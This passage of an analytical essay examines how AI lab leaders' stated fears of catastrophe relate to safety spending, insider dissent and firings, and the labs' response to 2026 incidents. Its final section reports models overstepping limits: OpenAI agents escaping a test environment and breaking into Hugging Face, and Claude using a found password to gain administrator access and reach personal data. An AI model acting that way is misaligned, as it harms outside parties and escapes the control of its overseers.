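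Zuckerberg disagreed with the other four. He argued on 15 September that competition and liability already give each lab enough reason to be careful, and that any lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind", according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini in a February 2025 memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. He recommended a 60-hour week and told them to stop building "nanny products" and trust users more. Brin was complaining about filters and refusals, which are safeguards, so a lab could follow his advice and still fund plenty of alignment research. But he and Larry Page control Alphabet's shareholder vote, and staff who read the memo would have had little doubt that he valued speed.

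Leaders may have other reasons to talk about catastrophe. Altman has proposed an international body to certify AI companies, and critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest ones, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. But Amodei's positions have also caused him trouble. He says Anthropic's stance on chip policy made some of its own suppliers "very angry".

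### From a belief to a budget

A leader who believes AI is dangerous can fund research on the danger only if he controls the compute. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis recommended that frontier labs provide "sufficient resourcing" for safety and security research. The next month he gave up his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" at Google DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs model development and research there and reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis still chairs the lab and advises on its research, but he can probably only argue for a larger safety budget.

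Product teams can also take resources from research without anyone deciding to end the research. In a CNBC investigation carried by NBC Los Angeles in May 2025, people familiar with the matter said the group building Meta's chatbot and Llama models drew compute and staff away from FAIR, the company's long-term research lab. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong". FAIR wasn't a safety team, but a safety team without a product could lose resources in the same way. At OpenAI, as described earlier, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

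Launch dates are usually the chief executive's decision, so safety staff have to persuade one person, often quickly. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff messaged Amodei that people might use it to help create biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI* reports that he told them to take the time they needed, and that the model proved less risky than they had feared.

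The Anthropic team could name a model and a harm, and the company had a written threshold to check them against. Vaguer worries are easier to overrule. Two months later, for example, OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was "off". The company later called this "the wrong call".

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any major run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Staff who want to start the run need that argument, whereas previously the safety team might have needed evidence of danger to stop it. This should bring resources to research that the next run depends on. It does less for a researcher who wants processors to study a problem that may arise in two years. No launch or customer depends on that work, so whether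 the researcher gets the processors depends much more on what the leader believes.

### The race to the top, premise by premise

Amodei claims that his company's concern about risk also changes what its rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". The argument has four premises:

1. Good researchers prefer a lab with responsible practices, so rivals that lose candidates become interested in those practices.
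2. Customers and the media sometimes reward the same practices.
3. Other labs can adopt the safety methods that a lab publishes.
4. Rivals therefore copy enough for the total risk to be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

Amodei's evidence on hiring comes from experience. When candidates join because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Nobody outside the labs can check this, and a company can become more interested in a practice without spending more on it. thezvi adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice even if they joined for another reason, which would mislead rivals about what researchers want. Candidates also can't easily see how much compute a safety team gets, so pressure from hiring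 probably affects published policies more than budgets. This pressure may also weaken as AI does more of the research and labs depend less on any one recruit.

There is better evidence about customers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI had 25%. OpenAI disputes these figures. Both companies' reports to investors showed Anthropic slightly ahead in sales to developers who build on their models, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

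Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it does their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, used it to cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from 12 weeks or more to under 15 minutes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some office features to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. To find out how much customers value safety itself, we would need cases where they chose a safer model that was worse at the job or cost more for the same work.

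Customers also mean something narrower by safety, and meeting their needs doesn't require research on future models. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said their test is whether the model does what they asked. They want it to keep company secrets and resist people who try to trick it.

Labs do adopt safety methods that other labs publish, as the publication premise holds. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, some of which it took from rules Google DeepMind had published for one of its chatbots. Training on human feedback also spread from lab to lab. A lab doesn't have to be ahead of its competitors to spread a method this way. However, as the replacement argument implies, publication can make models safer without increasing what labs spend on safety.

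Labs appear to imitate each other's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy soon after it appeared, and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access soon after Amodei made the same commitment. thezvi thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have fallen short of that commitment, mostly because they have trade secrets to protect.

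Rivals have been slower to copy restraint that costs money. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and held it back to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said in 2026 that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, though he thought the world gained a few months.

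Imitation can still matter if it leads to a law, and legislators can more easily require a practice that several labs have adopted because companies can't claim it is impossible. The White House Accord, for example, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But labs that adopt a practice at that point are responding to government as well as to Anthropic's example.

### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

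Amodei concedes that his strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better for a lab in the lead, but a leading lab also accelerates the field. By some measures, Claude 3 was the most capable publicly available model when it came out in March 2024, so rivals had to beat it.

Some invented numbers show when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose four labs each do one unit of safety research a month and will build a dangerous system in 40 months, after 160 units of research. A fifth lab joins, does three units a month and inspires the others to do 1.5 each, for a total of nine. Its entry increases the research done before the system is built unless the added competition cuts the 40 months to less than about 18. If the other labs ignore its example, the total is seven units a month, and the break-even point rises to about 23 months.

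Some years of safety research are more useful than others. Amodei thinks safety research on the models of 2023 would have been of limited use, and compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, research matters most in the months just before a dangerous system is built. A lab that made that system arrive sooner by shortening the early, less useful years would have done less harm than the example implies, provided that it slowed down in time.

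thezvi objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If even the best current practices are far from adequate, as thezvi believes, this is a bad exchange. Amodei accepts that the race to the top also works, less powerfully, for a lab that isn't in the lead. A safety-minded lab could therefore stay slightly behind and keep part of the benefit, though it would have to give up some sales and recruits.

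### "If we stop, others will not"

People who fear AI often give that fear as a reason to build it. They think somebody will develop powerful AI even if they don't, and that some developers would be more reckless than others, so they conclude that a careful lab should stay at the frontier. Amodei wrote in September that choosing not to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

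But every lab can make this argument about the others. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter that asked for a pause. His fear of AI seems to have led him to start another competitor, much as enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The premise that other labs will continue if one stops is fairly strong. When Anthropic held back in 2022, another company went ahead. American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, by Amodei's estimate in WPXI, and are even closer to one another, so a lab that stopped for good would probably delay dangerous AI by months rather than years.

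But this is an argument against one lab stopping, and it has little bearing on how a lab should divide its compute. Suppose Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12% and took it all from capabilities research. If progress depended only on compute, a six-month capabilities project would take about 12 days longer. The delay could be longer if the best researchers moved to safety as well, but it would still be small compared with a lead of several months, so "others will build it anyway" is a poor reason to reject the change.

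Rivals' beliefs about risk may matter as much as their speed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind races to catch up. This outcome ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but shrinking its supply of chips does not end it. If the model is right, published research on how AI models go wrong could make restraint safer for everyone, and a lab that justifies racing by its rivals' carelessness would have a good reason to fund that research.

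Amodei responds to the charge of racing by saying that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be made safe, "we would stop". He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. One example is its Mythos model, which it held back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

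thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that AI couldn't be built safely, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer. A yes would mean that competition is the main obstacle, whereas a no would mean that Amodei values continued progress for its own sake, or doubts that a full stop is necessary.

Commercial pressure also makes a promise to pause less reliable. In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this "even harder" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). He had earlier warned that if the company sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing". Later in February, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause.

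This admission is compatible with the claim that safety wins customers if customers pay for safeguards but not for long-term research or delayed releases. In that case, a leader's beliefs matter mainly for the work that customers don't pay for.

### Whether stated concern predicts spending

If leaders' beliefs determined spending, the labs with the most worried leaders would fund the most safety research. Comparable spending figures don't exist, so the table uses the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers, which excludes unpublished work.

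| Lab | Its best-known leader's position | Safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement and wants legal limits on the pace of development | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed it and wants a standards body | 40 |
| OpenAI | Altman signed it and wants limits on superintelligence | 28 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg didn't sign it and thinks existing incentives are enough | 9 |
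| xAI | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down | 0 |

The pattern among the four labs other than xAI is less convincing than it looks. If we rank Amodei as the most concerned, Zuckerberg as the least, and Hassabis and Altman as equal, the labs would line up this way by chance one time in twelve. Leaving out xAI also discards the clearest counterexample, since Musk has warned about AI for years. The estimates of safety staff are no more decisive, because Anthropic was growing so fast that the share of its staff working on safety may have been close to the average for the four labs counted.

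Leaders with very different views on risk can all accept delays, at least when they are worried about a particular system. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg gave liability and users' trust as reasons for labs to take such care. OpenAI's leaders, who worry much more publicly about losing control of AI, say they paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its own training delay in November.

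Five companies are too few to separate the effect of a leader's beliefs from everything else that differs between them. Anthropic has a chief executive who is unusually worried about risk, but it also has founders with half the votes, business customers who want reliability, and staff who joined because of safety. Any of these could explain its safety research. Safety research could also influence what leaders say, because a lab that already has a strong safety team has more to gain when its leader talks about risk.

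A change of leader within one lab could be better evidence of a leader's influence, because much else stays the same. Google DeepMind has just had such a change, with Hassabis handing over daily control. If Google published its safety teams' compute for the year before and the year after, a sharp change that its rivals didn't share would suggest that the person in charge affects how much those teams get. The evidence would still be limited, because Pichai approved the budget in both years and the incidents of 2026 would have affected it whoever ran the lab.

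## What insiders report about discussing catastrophic risk

Lab heads can talk about catastrophe in whatever terms they choose, but their employees usually have less freedom, and this can affect which safety research a lab funds.

### How careful wording can shrink a budget

Suppose a safety team wants 500 processors to find out whether its lab's next model would hide dangerous abilities from testers. The best argument for the project is that such a model could cause a disaster, but a memo saying so might reach a journalist or be quoted in court. So the team writes that it wants to make testing "more reliable". The request then competes with dozens of product improvements, most of which will help customers sooner, so a manager comparing the written requests will probably turn it down.

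Avoiding talk of catastrophic risk also makes it harder to publish and recruit. A paper has to explain why its problem matters, and a paper on deceptive AI that leaves out the worst case may look like a study of a minor bug. A job advertisement that can't mention losing control of AI will attract fewer of the people who want to prevent it. With fewer papers and recruits, a team then has less to show at the next budget meeting.

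Two former OpenAI employees have described limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team until October 2024, wrote when he left that he had struggled to publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He accepted that a company needs some limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate" was crucial.

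Neither man linked the limits on publishing to a smaller budget, and a leader who already shares a team's fears doesn't need a memo about them. The limits could plausibly reduce spending, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

From 2019 or earlier until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which often made up most of their pay.

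Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He described the terms to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, whose story appeared days after Jan Leike's public departure. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

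In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
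- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had used non-disparagement terms in some agreements, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The law also protects some employees who report these risks, mainly those whose job is to manage them, but only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, so it offers little to a researcher who posts a warning on social media. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in autumn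 2026, the researcher Alex Turner was still asking for whistleblower protections, according to thezvi.

More visibly, current employees now discuss catastrophic risk under their own names. On 10 September 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI fired both of them about three weeks later.

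### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, filmed interviews to collect this kind of testimony. It recorded 22 and initially published 12, all with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

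Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the 2024 letter, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Irving also told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much the problem depends on coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

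The 12 interviews are a poor guide to what lab employees think in general. Palisade says it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety staff are overrepresented. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who no longer works there and runs Palisade. Palisade doesn't seem to have published how many people declined, and we can't tell whether those who did were afraid, indifferent or busy.

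thezvi thinks that labs discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by not giving permission, and that this is especially common at Anthropic. The lack of current Anthropic staff in the series fits this claim, but it could also reflect whom Palisade knows. Two senior Anthropic researchers had discussed extinction publicly only weeks earlier. They may have found it easier to post in their own words than to let an outside group film and edit them.

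A broader survey suggests Nanda's estimate is fairly ordinary. SMARTmania reports that AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe harm. Among the 1,489 who answered that question, the median was 10% and the mean 18%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, so this survey has a selection problem too, though probably a smaller one.

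### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

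Coxon also wrote that many lab executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes the passage. He named nobody, so the claim is hard to check.

Anthropic didn't immediately comment, but two of its senior researchers did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models' thinking, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that companies keep building AI because of commercial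 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These replies support Coxon's claim that people inside Anthropic are afraid. They also make it harder to argue that Anthropic silences all such talk, since both men run research teams and replied under their own names.

Coxon's testimony is less informative about safety budgets, because he worked on making models more capable and had no special view of how much compute the safety teams received. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but that compromises are inevitable when companies compete. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders could care a great deal about safety and still underfund it.

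Coxon gave up money by resigning, although some people suspect that anyone who resigns like this wants attention or has already made a fortune. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also no longer had a financial reason to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful.

His departure was unusual for Anthropic, which departing staff had rarely criticized in public. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher there, had left in February 2026 with a letter about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but he was also writing about dangers beyond AI and planned to study poetry.

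### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in the Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his central charge that OpenAI fails to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

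Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. This reply answers the accusation that OpenAI never slows down, but not the one about whom it hires. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, called Robinson's main criticism "substantial and correct".

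Robinson isn't mainly worried about extinction, as thezvi points out, so it is difficult to dismiss him as a "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. This may have made it easier for him to argue his case inside the company, since a manager can discuss redundancy and incident planning without mentioning the end of the world. He still left because he thought the company wasn't careful enough. If he was right, describing a danger in respectable terms doesn't guarantee that a lab will spend enough time on it.

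In an interview with Ezra Klein, he said that alignment is a scientific problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it, rather than one held back by a lack of resources or effort. If this is literally true, doubling the alignment budget might achieve little in the short run. But scientists who don't know how to solve a problem usually need time to find out, and he said OpenAI was failing to provide that time before releases.

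### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired a third person along with Korbak and Balesni, Jasmine Wang, who was a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It didn't publish details, but the three researchers gave their own accounts on social media and in an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

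| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | The researcher's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she reported the accidental click within minutes |
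| Balesni | Putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, in his own description | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material with other organisations |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

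The three also denied leaking a story about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring, which required him to talk to people outside OpenAI. The letter argued that the leak had damaged that work.

OpenAI responded the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company also agreed with the letter that the industry needs to keep its models monitorable.

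Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI won't describe the further breach, and nobody has released the messages to METR or the policies that applied at the time. OpenAI probably didn't fire the three just for having alarming opinions, because 394 of its employees had signed the July letter on pacing AI development and the company had endorsed it. But a lab may tolerate employees sharing such opinions and still punish them for giving an outside investigator technical details that could embarrass the company, even though those details are often more useful for safety.

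Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI has denied that it fired him for raising concerns.

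The dismissals' effect on other staff depends more on what those staff now believe than on who was right. An OpenAI researcher who finds something strange in a test might have messaged an outside expert the same day last summer. Now she may ask a lawyer first, wait a week, or drop the matter, and the lab would get less safety research from the same budget. Wang warned her former colleagues that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what staff may share, which the letter also requested.

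One fear the researchers expressed in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November, OpenAI signed the previously described agreement with METR and three other evaluators, though with narrower access than Altman had promised.

### Accusations of hype and of recklessness

A lab that talks openly about catastrophe also risks looking dishonest. Some accuse labs of using the warnings as advertising, since a product powerful enough to destroy the world must also be capable of everyday work. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

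Another accusation is regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour your own company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing this through "fear-mongering". Hindustan Times notes that some people similarly saw the calls for strict regulation in September 2026 as an attempt to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

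Safety laws can favor large companies over small ones. If a law costs every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million loses half. But a lab that benefits from a rule can still be right that it is needed.

thezvi argues that labs trying to spread fear for profit wouldn't discourage their own employees from talking about it, and the most worried employees wouldn't need to resign to speak freely. This is a fairly good reply to the advertising theory. It is weaker against regulatory capture, because a company might want its chief executive to make a careful case for regulation while keeping its staff from saying that it has no plan. The resignations are better evidence that the fear is sincere, at least among the people who resigned. Coxon gained nothing from higher barriers for Anthropic's rivals.

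These suspicions can make safety research less valuable to a lab. If the lab publishes an experiment in which its model deceives people, and half the readers take the paper for an advertisement, the lab gets less credit for the work. Independent researchers can help by repeating the experiment, but they need access to the model.

Labs also get criticised for continuing to build. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 by 24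 November, included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI development to go faster.

Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest overall safety grade of any company it compared, and xAI a failing one. Critics still singled out Anthropic, presumably because it had claimed to be safe and was about to sell shares. The grade and the criticism can both be right, because a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still not careful enough. A lab's leaders might respond to such criticism by funding more safety research, or by making fewer promises and claims about safety. If a lab stops describing itself as careful, its safety teams have one less argument when they ask for compute.

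### Existential risk in a share prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus shows how lawyers and investors shape the way a company describes catastrophe. Hindustan Times reported that, in more than 90 pages of risk factors, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or if the systems replicate or operate with great autonomy. The same section covers copyright disputes and possible special taxes on AI.

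Hubinger had given a probability and a time frame, and said Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The quoted warning has no number or date. A broad warning protects the company from lawsuits for hiding the danger, while a probability would let investors later argue that it was wrong or that managers had privately used a different one.

Securities law therefore made Anthropic mention existential risk to investors, which it might have preferred not to do, but also discouraged it from being precise about it. An investor who wanted to know whether Anthropic was spending enough on alignment would have learned more from Hubinger's post.

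The listing may have restricted employees too. US law limits how companies promote their shares before selling them, so a company preparing to list usually tells staff to be careful in public. Anthropic had confidentially filed its first papers in June. Such warnings might explain some of the reluctance thezvi describes, although they didn't stop Hubinger or Marks from speaking in September. If they were an important reason, current Anthropic employees should find it easier to speak in 2027.

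### Who speaks and who stays

People who leave a lab can speak more freely than those who stay, and they may also have been more worried to begin with. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are very worried about catastrophe. If 30% of the worried researchers speak publicly and only 2% of the others do, outsiders will hear from 60 worried researchers and 16 others. Nearly 80% of the people they hear from will be worried, compared with 20% of the lab's researchers.

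Financial interests can also discourage insiders from criticizing a lab. Employees who resign lose their unvested shares, and former employees who still own shares may lose money if they damage the company. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves a lab for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would be useful, but a large holding wouldn't necessarily make a critic less credible, since criticizing the company goes against a shareholder's financial interest. A critic who has sold everything has less to lose by speaking, but that doesn't make the warning false.

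People who still work at the labs seem to share the worry of those who leave. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda were all still employed when they spoke, and over a thousand current employees signed the pacing letter, although it asked only for ways to slow down and didn't require signatories to believe that extinction was likely. If Marks is right that senior staff are more concerned, the people with the most influence over budgets are among the most worried, but he was giving his impression rather than survey results.

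Resignations can also change how a lab spends its money. If 50 of the 200 worried researchers leave and the lab hires 50 replacements with the usual mix of views, the worried share falls from 20% to 16%. Fewer people will then argue for safety when managers divide up the compute. A public resignation may make up for this by putting outside pressure on the lab, but the researcher can't know in advance whether it will. Coxon's post reached over 115 million views, far more than most resignations get.

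## What moved resources to safety after the 2026 incidents

In the second half of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and moved people and compute to safety work. We know when most of the pressures on the labs began, so we can compare what the labs did before and after. Several pressures often began within days of each other, though, which makes their effects hard to separate.

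### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security and related work |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| By 28 July | 1,134 people, nearly all at four big labs, sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta reports a break-in by its Muse model |
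| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training too |
| 18 September | Google discloses that Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Labs sign the White House Accord |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delayed training run |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
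| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay and moves more staff; OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence |

The break-ins all happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They got into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

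OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. A testing contractor had left the internet connected by mistake, so Claude hadn't needed to escape from anything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that in one incident, a model with an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to someone else's system and reached an individual's personal data. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

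The employees' letter asked for the government's help in slowing development and didn't ask any lab to pause alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on 28 July, with 533 signatories from Anthropic (about a tenth of its staff), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. More people signed later.

Many of the signatories had a great deal of authority, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The letter was therefore partly a statement by management, not simply a demand from lower-level staff.

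### What OpenAI gave up

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one.

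On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself. Eleven days later the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

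OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no amount. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Astra's allocation of processors fell by 59.2% during the pause, but that other models received about 85% of the freed processors. That left only about 9% of Astra's former allocation for anything else. A lab can therefore slow its most dangerous project while spending very little more on safety.

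OpenAI gave safety researchers one advantage by moving safety and alignment jobs to its new secure systems first. Those jobs could restart while many other Astra jobs waited.

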